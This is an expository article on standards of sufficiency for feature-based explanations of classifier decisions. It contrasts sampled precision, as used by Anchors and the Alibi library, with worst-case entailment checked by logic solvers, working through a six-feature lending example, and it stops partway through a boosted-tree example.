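# Sampled precision and worst-case entailment as standards for sufficient explanations

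## What makes part of an input a sufficient explanation?

A sufficient explanation of a classifier's decision is a part of the input that was enough by itself to settle the decision. A classifier is a program or formula that sorts inputs into classes, such as loan applications into "approve" and "refuse". Many classifiers are too complicated for a person to follow, so the field of explainable AI tries to provide shorter accounts of their decisions. Much of this work concerns the input variables, or features. Feature attribution methods score every feature for its importance, while feature selection methods pick out a few features on the grounds that those were enough to settle the decision.

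How much a selected part of an input explains depends on what "sufficient" means. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) illustrate this with a loan applicant whom a classifier has approved. An explanation that guarantees approval might have to list six facts: account age, citizenship, income, debt-to-income ratio, length of credit history and time in employment. An explanation with only income and debt-to-income ratio is much easier to understand, but perhaps 2% of the applicants who match on those two facts are refused. Someone could reasonably call either list sufficient, but only the longer one rules out a refusal for every matching applicant.

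### Completions and counterexamples

*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) gives the usual definitions. Each feature has a domain, the set of values it can take. The input domain contains every combination of those values, including combinations that nobody has observed. A classifier f assigns a class to every point of the input domain, and an instance is a particular input v together with its prediction f(v).

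An explanation consists of a set S of features, called the fixed set, held at the values they have in the input v. A completion is any full input that agrees with v on the fixed set, and C(S) is the set of all completions. With n yes-or-no features, k of them fixed, there are 2^(n−k) completions, including v itself. A counterexample is a completion for which f gives a different prediction than it does for v.

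Sufficiency then comes down to whether the prediction survives when the features outside S vary. Standards differ in which completions count and in how many of those may be counterexamples. Four versions recur in the literature:

| Standard | Condition on the fixed set S |
|---|---|
| Worst-case entailment | f(x) = f(v) for all x ∈ C(S) |
| Probability threshold | Pr[f(x) = f(v), given x ∈ C(S)] ≥ τ, for x drawn from a distribution D |
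| Background constraint | f(x) = f(v) for all x ∈ C(S) that satisfy φ |
| Distance limit | f(x) = f(v) for all x ∈ C(S) with ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε |

A set of fixed feature values meets the worst-case entailment standard if every input in the domain that shares those values gets the same prediction. If removing any feature from the set would break this guarantee, the set is an abductive explanation. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) calls this a *sufficient reason* for binary classifiers, and "prime implicant explanation" is another term for the same thing.

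The probability in the second row is called the precision of the fixed set. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) takes this term from earlier work and assumes that all inputs are equally likely, so precision is the share of completions that keep the prediction. A fixed set is a probabilistic explanation if its precision has been computed or bounded and found to reach the threshold τ. The method in *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) instead uses sampled precision, an estimate from a finite number of drawn completions.

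The formula φ in the third row is a background constraint, a rule about which combinations of values are possible. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, give the example of two drugs that doctors never prescribe together. The reason "The patient took drug A and did not take drug B" is redundant, because the first half implies the second. Gorji and Rubin treat the classifier as undefined on impossible inputs, so whatever it outputs there cannot count against an explanation. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, extend the idea from yes-or-no classifiers to any classifier that a logical reasoning tool can handle.

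The standard in the last row comes from Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*. A set of fixed features that meets this standard is a distance-restricted explanation. Distance can be measured in several ways. Hamming distance counts the features on which two inputs differ, while for numerical features one can add up the sizes of the differences. Their example is a classifier that outputs 1 when 0 < x1 < 2 and 4x1 ≥ x2 + x3, and they explain its output at (1, 1, 1). Over the whole input domain, the only abductive explanation is all three features, since any one of them, left free, can vary enough to change the output. If the differences may add up to at most 1, fixing x1 is enough. Fixing x1 is still enough for a total difference of up to 2, where x2 + x3 can reach 4, but not for any larger total.

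A fixed set that meets worst-case entailment also meets the other three conditions. The Hamming distance condition is equivalent to worst-case entailment when its limit equals the number of features, because the limit then excludes nothing. The probabilistic condition is equivalent to worst-case entailment when its threshold is 1, and Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) use this in *Unifying Formal Explanations* to fit the strict and probabilistic definitions into one framework. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, likewise writes entailment as a conditional probability equal to 1, under a uniform distribution over discrete values.

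That equivalence requires the distribution to give every completion some weight. If D gives no weight to impossible inputs, a precision of 1 amounts to the background-constraint standard instead. With continuous features, precision can also be 1 even though a counterexample exists, because a single isolated point can have probability zero.

### A lender with six yes-or-no features

Suppose a lender's classifier looks at six features. The first, x1, is 1 if the applicant's income is adequate. The others, x2 to x6, stand for five credit records, and each is 1 if that record is clean. The lender approves when income is adequate and at least one record is clean:

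f(x) = x1 ∧ (x2 ∨ x3 ∨ x4 ∨ x5 ∨ x6)

The applicant has all six features at 1, and the lender approves. The proposed explanation is that income was adequate.

Fixing x1 alone leaves 2^5 = 32 completions. The lender approves 31 of them and refuses the one with adequate income and five bad records. This counterexample makes {x1} fail worst-case entailment. If all 32 completions are equally likely, the precision of {x1} is 31/32, or about 0.97, which passes a threshold of 0.95 but fails one of 0.99. The counterexample differs on five features from the applicant whose approval is being explained, so {x1} is sufficient within Hamming distance 4 but not at distance 5. If five bad records cannot occur together, a background constraint removes the counterexample, and {x1} guarantees approval for every possible applicant with adequate income.

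The lender and the applicant are the same in all these verdicts. The verdicts differ only on whether one of the 64 inputs in the domain should count, and how heavily.

The probability standard leaves the most to choice here, because the weight of that one input depends on D. Suppose each record is independently bad with probability 0.8. All five are then bad with probability 0.8^5, about 0.33, and the precision of {x1} falls to about 0.67. About one in three of these applicants with an adequate income is refused, so "your income was adequate" poorly explains why any of them got a loan.

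A distribution can also raise precision. Koriche and colleagues use one that favors inputs similar to the applicant. It weights each input in proportion to exp(−σh), where h is the input's Hamming distance from the applicant and the user chooses σ. At σ = 0 this is the uniform distribution. At σ = 1 each record turns bad with probability about 0.27, and the precision of {x1} rises to about 0.999. The same fixed set for the same applicant therefore scores 0.67, 0.97 or 0.999 depending on the distribution, so a precision figure means little unless the reader knows which distribution was used.

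Another common choice is the empirical distribution, which gives weight only to inputs in a dataset. Applicants with adequate income and five bad records are then weighted by how often they appear in the dataset. If none appear, the precision of {x1} is 1, whatever the lender would do with such an applicant.

A uniform precision close to 1 also does not mean that entailment nearly holds in any useful sense. With k credit records instead of five, the uniform precision of {x1} is 1 − 2^(−k). With ten records it exceeds 0.999, but the same kind of counterexample still exists. If each record is bad with probability 0.8, the precision with ten records is only 0.89, and it takes fourteen records to pass 0.95.

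A sufficient explanation also applies only to particular values and a particular decision. For an applicant with inadequate income, fixing x1 at 0 entails refusal, whatever the credit records show. Income is thus an abductive explanation of that refusal, though not of the approval above. Bassan and colleagues also define a global version, in which the same features must suffice for every input in the domain. For this lender, the global version needs all six features, because any one of the five records might be an applicant's only clean one.

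### Small explanations

Fixing every feature always meets every standard, since the only completion left is the input itself. Sufficiency is therefore interesting only if the set of fixed features must also be small. Small sets are also easier for people to reason about. Koriche and colleagues cite psychological work reporting that people hold about seven separate items in short-term memory and can reason about only four or five interacting variables.

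A fixed set can be "small" in two senses. It is subset-minimal if it meets the chosen standard and no proper subset of it does. It is minimum-size if it meets the standard and no set with fewer features does. Every minimum-size set is subset-minimal, but a subset-minimal set may not be minimum-size, as Bassan and colleagues show with the formula x1 ∨ (x2 ∧ x3) at the input (1, 1, 1). Fixing x1 guarantees the output, so {x1} is minimum-size. Fixing both x2 and x3 also guarantees it, but fixing only one of them doesn't, so {x2, x3} is subset-minimal even though it is twice as large. An abductive explanation only has to be subset-minimal.

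For the lender, an abductive explanation of the approval must contain x1, because otherwise income could drop to 0. Since {x1} alone fails, the explanation must also contain a clean record, and one is enough. The abductive explanations are therefore the five pairs {x1, x2} to {x1, x6}, all of minimum size. But under the uniform distribution and a threshold of 0.95, the minimal explanation is {x1} alone. If each record is bad with probability 0.8, the minimal explanation at the same threshold is again income and one clean record.

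An explanation that includes x2 does not show that x2 mattered more than x3, because one input can have several explanations. In a majority vote among eleven yes-or-no features, all equal to 1, any six features form an abductive explanation, so there are 462 of them. Bassan and colleagues use the same voting rule to show that the number of explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features.

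Checking that a set is subset-minimal is easier under some standards than under others. Adding a feature to the fixed set can only remove completions, so it never creates a counterexample. Worst-case entailment is therefore monotone, meaning that if a set meets it, every set containing that set does too. This makes it enough to check that the set fails the standard when each feature is dropped on its own. The same is true of the background-constraint and distance standards.

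Precision, by contrast, can fall when an explanation includes more true facts about the application. Suppose a second approved applicant has adequate income, a bad first record (x2 = 0) and four clean ones. Fixing x1 alone again gives uniform precision 31/32. Fixing both x1 and x2 leaves 16 completions, one of which is still the applicant with five bad records, so precision drops to 15/16, or 0.9375. The larger set therefore fails the 0.95 threshold that the smaller one passes.

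Izza and colleagues therefore add a weaker notion. A set is locally minimal if it passes the threshold and dropping any single feature makes it fail, even if dropping two at once would leave a set that passes. For example, suppose a classifier has two features that each take the values 0, 1 or 2, and it outputs "yes" when both equal 1 or neither does. At the input (1, 1), fixing both features gives precision 1, fixing either one alone gives 1/3, and fixing nothing gives 5/9. At a threshold of 0.5 the pair is locally minimal, but the empty set also passes, so the pair is not subset-minimal. This difference seems to matter more for definitions than in practice, since Izza and colleagues found in their 2022 experiments that locally minimal sets were most often subset-minimal too.

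Koriche and colleagues also describe fixing a size limit k and looking for the set with the lowest error (1 minus the precision), instead of fixing τ and looking for the smallest set that reaches it. For the first applicant, under the uniform distribution, the best single feature is income, with an error of 1/32, and the best pair has no error.

### What could flip the decision

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose change can flip the decision while all other features keep their values. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) describes abductive explanations as answers to "Why did I get the loan?" and contrastive ones as answers to "Why didn't I get the loan?". The first applicant's approval has two contrastive explanations. One is {x1}, because losing an adequate income is enough for a refusal. The other is {x2,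 x3, x4, x5, x6}, because all five records would have to go bad for a refusal if income stayed adequate.

Abductive and contrastive explanations determine each other. A hitting set of a collection of sets contains at least one member of each, and it is minimal if no member can be removed without missing one of the sets. Building on Raymond Reiter's work on diagnosis from the 1980s, Ignatiev and colleagues proved that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. Fixing a set of features guarantees the decision exactly when the set includes at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. If it includes none from some contrastive explanation, all the features in that explanation are free to change, and the decision can flip. For the lender, a minimal hitting set consists of x1 from the first contrastive explanation and one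 record from the second, which gives the same five pairs as before.

Huang and Marques-Silva proved the same duality under a distance limit, and Yu and colleagues proved it under background constraints. If inputs must stay within Hamming distance 4, or if five bad records are impossible, the applicant's second contrastive explanation disappears and {x1} is the only hitting set left. The duality no longer holds under a probability threshold below 1. For example, {x1} meets a threshold of 0.95 on the uniform distribution even though it shares no features with the second contrastive explanation.

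Constraints can also make a contrastive explanation longer. Yu and colleagues describe a classifier that predicts a low income for a separated man whose household relationship is "not in family". Changing his marital status to married would flip the prediction, but under their constraint a man who is "not in family" must be separated, so his marital status cannot change alone. The contrastive explanation must also include his household relationship.

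## What does an Anchors precision score guarantee?

Anchors is a popular method that judges sufficiency by sampling. It submits altered inputs to a classifier and records the predictions without examining the classifier's internals, so it works on neural networks as well as small decision trees. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) described an early version, and Ribeiro and colleagues published the full method in 2018. Anchors produces an if-then rule with a precision score. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", the rule is that if a text contains both "not" and "bad", the classifier predicts positive, with a precision of at least 0.95.

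### How the search works

An anchor is a set of conditions that the explained input x satisfies. For text, each condition requires a particular word from x to be present. For tables, each condition fixes the value of a categorical feature or restricts a numerical feature to a range, such as 28 < age ≤ 37. Anchors on numerical features are therefore looser than the fixed sets defined above, which hold features at their exact values.

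The method also needs a perturbation distribution D, from which it draws altered versions of x. It measures the precision of a rule A, written prec(A), on the inputs from D that satisfy A.

Nobody can feasibly compute this exactly for an arbitrary model and distribution. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore require only that a rule reach the threshold τ with high probability:

P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

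The Anchors paper sets τ to 0.95 and δ to 0.05. A rule's precision is a fixed number, so the outer probability refers only to random variation in the sample used to estimate it.

A rule that matches x exactly always qualifies, but it doesn't apply to any other input. The method therefore looks for the qualifying rule with the largest coverage, which is the probability that an input drawn from D satisfies the rule.

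The search starts with the empty rule, which applies to every input. In each round, it adds each possible condition to the current rule separately and keeps the extended rule with the highest estimated precision. To make this choice with few calls to the model, Ribeiro and colleagues use KL-LUCB, an algorithm for multi-armed bandit problems, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines in as few pulls as possible. Here each candidate rule corresponds to a machine, and a pull draws an input that satisfies the rule. The result is 1 if the model repeats its original prediction and 0 if it doesn't.

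KL-LUCB keeps a confidence interval around each candidate's average. If a share p of n samples kept the prediction, the lower end of the interval is the smallest q for which n · KL(p, q) ≤ β, where

KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

and β grows as δ shrinks. At each step the algorithm takes one more sample for the candidate with the best average and one for the rival with the highest upper bound. It stops once the rival's upper bound exceeds the leader's lower bound by no more than a tolerance ε, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the winner's true precision is then within 0.1 of the best candidate's.

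After a rule wins a round, the method keeps sampling it until the lower bound on its precision rises above τ or the upper bound falls below τ. In the first case the rule qualifies as an anchor, and in the second the search adds another condition.

This greedy search cannot undo a bad early choice, and it looks for short rules without measuring coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use a beam search in their experiments. It keeps the ten best candidates in each round and returns the qualifying rule with the largest coverage. It can also drop any candidate that covers less than the best anchor found so far, since adding conditions can't increase coverage.

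For the lender with six yes-or-no features, under uniform sampling, the empty rule has a precision of 31/64, or 0.48. Requiring a clean first record raises this only to 0.50, while requiring an adequate income raises it to 31/32, or 0.97. The method therefore selects the income rule, {x1}, in the first round, and this rule meets the threshold with a coverage of one half. Adding a clean record would make approval certain but would halve the coverage, so the method leaves it out. Maximizing coverage under a precision threshold favors rules that fail nearly as often as the threshold permits.

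### Where the altered inputs come from

For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues draw rows from a validation dataset and overwrite the features that the rule mentions, leaving the rest of each row unchanged. This preserves the correlations among the unchanged features, but not their correlations with the overwritten ones.

For example, suppose half of the lender's applicants have an adequate income and none of them has five bad records, while 20% of the others do. Among real applicants with an adequate income, {x1} never fails. But Anchors writes "adequate income" into rows from both groups, so about 10% of its samples combine an adequate income with five bad records. The estimated precision is near 0.90, so {x1} fails the test.

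For text, the published method replaces words outside the rule with random words of the same part of speech, favoring words of similar meaning. The altered sentences have the same length as the original and are mostly coherent.

For images, the method divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighboring pixels. It keeps the patches in the rule and lays another image over the rest. Ribeiro and colleagues applied this to a photograph that the Inception-V3 network had classified as a beagle. The network still predicted "beagle" with over 90% confidence for composites in which the dog had no legs, was underwater or had a human body. They call this distribution "quite unrealistic" and say that the resulting anchors cannot support comparisons across images. In 2016 they had argued that such composites, although they "look nothing like real images", give more robust explanations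 than covering patches in gray. A precision of 0.95 here means that the prediction holds for 95% of the composites that keep the rule's patches. It doesn't measure how often the prediction would hold across real photographs.

### Tests on new inputs and on people

Ribeiro and colleagues tested their anchors on three tabular datasets, which concerned income, re-arrest after prison and loan repayment. They trained three kinds of model on each dataset, generated anchors on validation rows and applied them to separate test rows. Average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7% across the nine combinations of model and dataset, and only two averages, both on the re-arrest data, fell below 95%. Average coverage ranged from 1.1% to 28.6%.

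This is good evidence for anchors on tabular data, because the test used real rows, whereas the search had used partly artificial ones. But the results are averages, so individual rules may have done much worse. Ribeiro and colleagues did not run this test on text or images.

*Assessing Explanation Quality by Venn Prediction* (Alkhatib, Boström and Johansson, 2022) proposed checking each rule separately on real calibration data. If a rule applies to n calibration inputs and the model gives the expected prediction on k of them, the method reports a range from k/(n+1) to (k+1)/(n+1). A rule that applies to five inputs and is right on all of them gets a range of 0.83 to 1. Even with no errors, a rule must apply to 19 inputs before the lower end reaches 0.95, and a rule with 1.1% coverage needs about 1,700 calibration rows to find that many. Narrow anchors are therefore hard to verify on real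 data, no matter how many artificial samples the search has drawn.

On 12 datasets, Alkhatib and colleagues compared anchors with rules mined from conditions that often occur together. The mined rules' lower bounds were higher on average. Anchors did better when inputs that no rule covered counted as zero.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether anchors help people predict a model's output. Their 26 participants had taken or were taking a machine learning course. On the income and re-arrest data, participants browsed ten predictions and later saw two explanations, one at a time. They predicted the model's output on ten random test cases before seeing any explanation, and on ten more after each one. Another task used a system that answers questions about pictures. Participants were asked to answer only if very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". The study compared anchors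 with LIME, which gives each feature a weight in a simple linear model. The table gives the percentage of answers that were correct, with the percentage of cases answered in parentheses.

| Explanation seen | Income | Re-arrest | Picture 1 | Picture 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 (79.6) | 83.1 (63.5) | 61.5 (39.8) | 68.4 (30.8) |
| One from LIME | 68.3 (89.2) | 98.1 (55.4) | 57.5 (71.5) | 76.3 (54.2) |
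| One anchor | 100.0 (43.1) | 97.8 (24.6) | 93.0 (31.9) | 98.9 (27.3) |

Anchors mostly helped people recognize when they didn't know. On the income data, participants with one anchor answered 43% of cases and got them all right. With one LIME explanation, they answered 89%, getting roughly 61% of all cases right and 28% wrong. Participants were also faster with anchors, taking 13 seconds per income prediction compared with 28.5 with LIME. A second anchor raised the share of income cases answered to 62% but lowered accuracy to 87.4%, slightly below the 89.9% for two LIME explanations.

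In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) later had 32 trained undergraduates answer every case, without the option to abstain. They balanced the cases so that participants could not succeed by guessing the true label, and compared accuracy before and after participants saw explanations. Anchors raised accuracy by 5.0 percentage points on tables and 1.7 points on text, but neither gain was statistically significant. LIME raised it by 11.3 points on tables, which was significant. The 95% intervals for anchors extend about nine points on either side of these estimates, so a useful benefit remains possible.

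*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) used a trained algorithm instead of human participants. After 100 training examples, it correctly predicted 94.7% of outputs with anchors, 85.7% without explanations and 100% with LIME. However, the algorithm received an explanation of each case it had to predict, which makes the task easier.

### Confidence, failure rate and distribution

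The original settings give an anchor a 95% precision threshold and a 95% confidence level, which are easy to confuse. τ = 0.95 allows the prediction to change on up to 5% of the inputs drawn under the rule. δ = 0.05 allows a 5% chance that the sample was misleading and the true precision is below τ. More samples can make the estimate more reliable, but they do not change the failure rate that τ permits. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, writes the anchor condition as a probability of at least 1 − δ that the prediction stays the same, so its δ is the permitted failure rate and the condition includes no confidence level.

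Both figures also depend on the distribution. Unlimited uniform sampling would establish the lender's 0.97 with certainty, but it would provide no evidence about a population with mostly bad records, where the precision of {x1} was only 0.67.

Many counterexamples can exist even when sampling finds none. Suppose a method draws n independent samples and the prediction never changes. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). That probability is below δ whenever p exceeds ln(1/δ)/n. So, with confidence 1 − δ, the failure rate is at most ln(1/δ)/n.

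For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 0.3%, much stricter than a threshold of 0.95 requires. But if the rule leaves 30 yes-or-no features free, it has 2^30 completions, or about 1.07 billion. Under uniform sampling, a failure rate of 0.3% still allows about 3.2 million counterexamples. Lowering the bound to one completion in 2^30 would take about 3.2 billion clean samples, so checking every completion would take about a third as many evaluations.

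For the lender's rule {x1}, twenty uniform samples miss the single counterexample, a refused applicant, with probability (31/32)^20, or 53%. It takes 95 samples to have a 95% chance of drawing it at least once. Anchors can still accept the rule after drawing the counterexample, because the rule's true precision of 0.97 is above the 0.95 threshold. With β = ln(1/δ), the lower bound on precision exceeds 0.95 after about 700 samples if the counterexample appears at its true rate. By then the method has drawn the refused applicant about 22 times, and it still returns {x1} as a valid anchor.

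Because an anchor can fail on some of the inputs it covers, two anchors with opposite predictions can also apply to the same input. Ribeiro and colleagues think this is unlikely, but if it happens, they suggest alerting the user and perhaps raising the precision threshold. Such a conflict is impossible under worst-case entailment, because the model would have to give the same input two different predictions.

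In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) studied what a user can deduce from an anchor about other predictions. They call an explanation informative if it can rule out some way of labeling a random sample of inputs, beyond what the original prediction already rules out. For decision trees of unlimited depth, anchors with a precision below 1 are uninformative, even when the user knows the precision exactly. This is because a deep enough tree can isolate each of finitely many points in a tiny region and give it any label, then adjust its labels elsewhere to keep the rule's precision the same. Anchors become informative if their precision is exactly 1 or if the user knows that the tree is shallow.

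This is a demanding test. A rule with precision 0.95 still makes the expected prediction likely for a new input from the same distribution, but it doesn't guarantee the prediction for any particular applicant.

### Anchors on text

In *A Sea of Words*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) worked out mathematically which anchors the method selects for simple text classifiers. They also found that the official code did not use the published distribution for text. As of February 2023, the code by default replaced each word outside the rule with an unknown-word placeholder, independently and with probability 1/2. Many of the resulting sentences are meaningless.

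A word can therefore drop out of the anchor because it occurs too often. Suppose a classifier predicts "positive" when a review contains both "very" and "good". If "very" appears m times, the coin flips remove every copy with probability 2^(−m). With four copies this is 1/16, so the rule {good} has a precision of 0.94 and misses the 0.95 threshold. With five copies it is 1/32, and {good} passes at 0.97. The anchor then omits "very", although the classifier still requires it. Lopardo and colleagues observed this switch when they ran the official code 100 times on each version of a review. The arithmetic is the same as in the lender example, with five copies of a word in place of five credit records.

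An anchor can also include words that the classifier ignores. Lopardo and colleagues proved that this cannot happen if the search examines every rule and uses each rule's exact precision. It can happen when precision is estimated from samples, and it did with the official code.

Their analysis also gives the number of samples needed to estimate the precision of all candidate rules reliably at once. A document of b words has about 2^b possible rules. With n samples for each rule, every estimate is within η of the true precision with probability at least 1 − 2^(b+1) · e^(−2nη²). For a 20-word sentence and η = 0.05, 95% confidence requires about 3,500 samples per rule. For a single rule chosen in advance, the same kind of bound requires about 740 samples.

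For linear classifiers, Lopardo and colleagues showed that the idealized search adds the words that push the prediction up most, weighted by how rare each word is. They compared the official code's anchors with this ranking by Jaccard similarity, the number of shared words divided by the number of words in either set. On three review datasets, the average similarity was 0.69, 0.35 and 0.32. For predictions made with less than 75% confidence, it rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59. When the classifier is very confident, many rules pass the threshold and the code picks among them more or less at random. Neural networks showed a similar pattern.

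### What current software checks

Alibi, a library of explanation methods from the software company Seldon, includes a version of Anchors. Its documentation says that words in a text can be replaced with placeholders, similar words, or words that a language model proposes, so precision scores for the same sentence can refer to different distributions. By default, the text search in Seldon's *anchor text* stops at the first valid rule instead of looking for the one with the largest coverage.

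Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_tabular* states the same guarantee as the 2018 paper, with τ = 0.95 but δ = 0.1. Seldon's search code is more lenient than this guarantee. It accepts a rule whose sample average is at least τ and whose lower bound is above τ − 0.05. For example, a rule that keeps the prediction on 190 of 200 samples passes with a lower bound of about 0.91. The default settings therefore give the user a nominal 90% confidence that the precision is above 0.90. Seldon's *anchor base* lists the 0.05 as a "margin around desired precision", but users cannot change it through the function they call for tables.

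The guarantee is only nominal because the bound assumes one rule and a sample size fixed in advance. The code instead checks the bound after every batch of samples and stops as soon as the rule passes. It may test a new rule in every round, and it reuses the samples that helped select the rule. Each of these practices makes a low-precision rule more likely to pass by luck. By default, Alibi follows a single candidate (a beam of one) and doesn't correct for these practices.

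If no rule passes the test, Alibi returns the best failing one, logs a warning and sets a success flag to false. Someone who reads only the rule could miss that it failed. The empty rule can also pass if a classifier gives the same answer for 98% of the sampled inputs, and the explanation then names no features.

Recent work has mostly made Anchors faster or offered alternatives. *ReasonX* (2026) presents a tool that extracts rules from a decision tree used in place of the model. On 100 test cases, the tool's rules had higher average precision and coverage than anchors, and it ran about 10 to 100 times faster, though anchors were shorter. Raising the precision threshold for Anchors made its rules longer and reduced their coverage.

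*MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) reduces the sampling needed by reusing past explanations. The method stores a short, imprecise rule from each one. For a new input, it retrieves the rule of a similar past input and replaces the rule's features with the most similar features of the new input. It then adds conditions until the rule passes the usual precision test. For the language model Llama 3 8B on movie reviews, this cut the average time per explanation from 513 to 59 seconds and the number of samples by 87%. Speedups for the other models in the main comparison were 1.7 to 2.1 times. On Llama, average coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09, and average rule length rose from 4.3 to 5.4 conditions.

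The precision test in these experiments was weak, however, because Yu, Liu and Zhang set δ to 0.6. Under their main definition, a rule can pass with only 40% confidence that its precision reaches 0.95. Elsewhere they describe δ as the "high probability" itself, so they may have meant 60%. The next table shows how much such settings matter. Its last column gives the fewest samples a single rule would need to pass if the prediction never changed, taking β = ln(1/δ) and ignoring batch sizes.

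| Version | τ | δ | Required lower bound | Fewest clean samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 59 |
| Seldon (Alibi, tables) | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 22 |
| MAnchors experiments | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 10 |

All three versions would describe the result as an anchor with a precision threshold of 0.95. To interpret such a score, a reader also needs δ, the acceptance rule, the number of samples and the perturbation distribution.

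## What does worst-case entailment require, and what does it cost?

Worst-case entailment requires more knowledge of the classifier than Anchors does, because proving that no counterexample exists requires a complete mathematical description of the model and of the values each feature can take. It doesn't require a confidence level or a perturbation distribution, because it involves no sampling.

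### Where the standard comes from

In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) introduced the standard for learned classifiers under the name "prime-implicant explanation". They described an anchor as a probabilistic extension of a prime-implicant explanation. Their classifiers compute the probability of a class from the features and compare it with a threshold.

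In one of their examples, a classifier decides university admissions from four yes-or-no facts: whether the applicant has work experience, is applying for the first time, passed the entrance exam and has good grades. The classifier admits an applicant with all four. This decision has three abductive explanations. One is work experience and good grades. The other two each combine a first application and a passed exam with a third fact, either work experience or good grades.

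To find such explanations, Shih and colleagues first convert the classifier into a decision diagram, a flowchart that tests the features in a set order and merges branches that lead to the same results. The diagram makes the same decisions as the classifier, and an algorithm can extract the explanations from it. For a classifier that predicts the party of a member of the US Congress from 16 votes, the diagram covers all 65,536 possible voting records with 630 nodes.

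However, the conversion can require a great deal of computation. Shih and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard even for naive Bayes classifiers, which treat the features as independent within each class. No known algorithm solves an NP-hard problem quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) avoids the conversion by writing the classifier as a set of constraints and using a solver, a general program for logic and arithmetic problems, to answer queries about it one at a time. This works for any model that the solver's language can express. "Abductive" comes from abduction, reasoning that looks for hypotheses that would explain an observation. Here the observation is the prediction, and the hypotheses are the feature values.

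### How a solver checks a fixed set

A boosted tree model consists of many small decision trees, each of which adds a score to one class, and the model predicts the class with the highest total. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, encode such a model with a yes-or-no variable for each test in the trees and a numerical variable for each tree's score. Each path through a tree becomes an implication that if the tests have the answers along that path, the tree's score is the number at its end. Further equations add up the scores for each class. Together these constraints form a formula M, which holds exactly when the scores are the ones the model would compute.

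To check a fixed set S, the solver receives M together with the values of the features in S and the condition that some other class scores at least as high as the predicted class π. It then searches for values of the free features that satisfy all three. Any such values are a counterexample, and if the solver proves that none exist, S guarantees the prediction. In symbols, S entails π exactly when S ∧ M ∧ ¬π is unsatisfiable.

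When a few values already rule out a different prediction, the solver can discard every completion that contains them without checking each one. This lets it cover a domain with billions of inputs, or infinitely many.

Neural networks need a different encoding. In the common ReLU design, each neuron computes a weighted sum a of its inputs, then outputs a if a is positive and 0 otherwise. Ignatiev and colleagues (2018) write this as a = y − s, where the output y and the auxiliary number s cannot be negative, and add a switch z that is either 0 or 1. If z = 1, y must be 0, and if z = 0, s must be 0. For a = 3 this gives y = 3, and for a = −2 it gives y = 0 and s = 2. The result is a mixed integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each neuron adds a switch, so a network with 50 neurons has up to 2^50 combinations of switch settings, which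 cause most of the difficulty in solving the program.

### Dropping features one at a time

The deletion algorithm starts with every feature fixed and goes through the features once. For each one, the solver checks whether the other fixed features alone guarantee the prediction. If they do, the algorithm frees the feature permanently. Otherwise, it keeps the feature fixed. An input with n features therefore takes n checks.

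The lender in the earlier example approves applicants who have an adequate income and at least one clean record out of five. For the applicant with all six features at 1, the algorithm keeps x1 (income), because freeing it would make a refusal possible. It can free x2, x3, x4 and x5 in turn, because x6 still guarantees a clean record. It then has to keep x6, because freeing that too would allow five bad records. The result is {x1, x6}. Going through the records in reverse order gives {x1, x2}.

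One pass is enough because worst-case entailment is monotone. The algorithm kept x1 because the solver found a counterexample when x1 was freed. Later steps only free more features, so the same counterexample would still exist and trying to free x1 again would fail.

A single pass may still miss the smallest explanation. To find it, Ignatiev and colleagues use the hitting sets described earlier, but discover the sets to hit as they go. Each round proposes a smallest set of features that includes, for each counterexample so far, at least one of the features changed in that counterexample. If the solver finds a new counterexample, the features changed in it become another set to hit.

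For the lender, the first proposal is the empty set, and the solver might return a refused applicant who differs only in income. The next proposal is {x1}, which fails because of the applicant with five bad records. The next could be {x1, x2}, which passes. Each proposal only has to rule out the counterexamples found so far, so it is never larger than a smallest explanation, and the first one to pass is therefore a smallest explanation. In the worst case, though, the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of features.

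### Two explanations for a pit viper

The 2019 paper illustrates the method with a deliberately simple model that sorts animals into seven classes, with one tree per class and one test per tree. The last column of the table gives the scores for a pit viper.

| Class | Test | Score if yes | Score if no | Pit viper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian | Tail? | −0.0547 | 0.0079 | −0.0547 |
| Bird | Feathers? | 0.2853 | −0.0547 | −0.0547 |
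| Bug | Six legs? | 0.1842 | −0.0552 | −0.0552 |
| Fish | Fins? | 0.1946 | −0.0549 | −0.0549 |
| Invertebrate | Backbone? | −0.0550 | 0.1088 | −0.0550 |
| Mammal | Milk? | 0.3615 | −0.0537 | −0.0537 |
| Reptile | Venomous? | 0.0290 | −0.0445 | 0.0290 |

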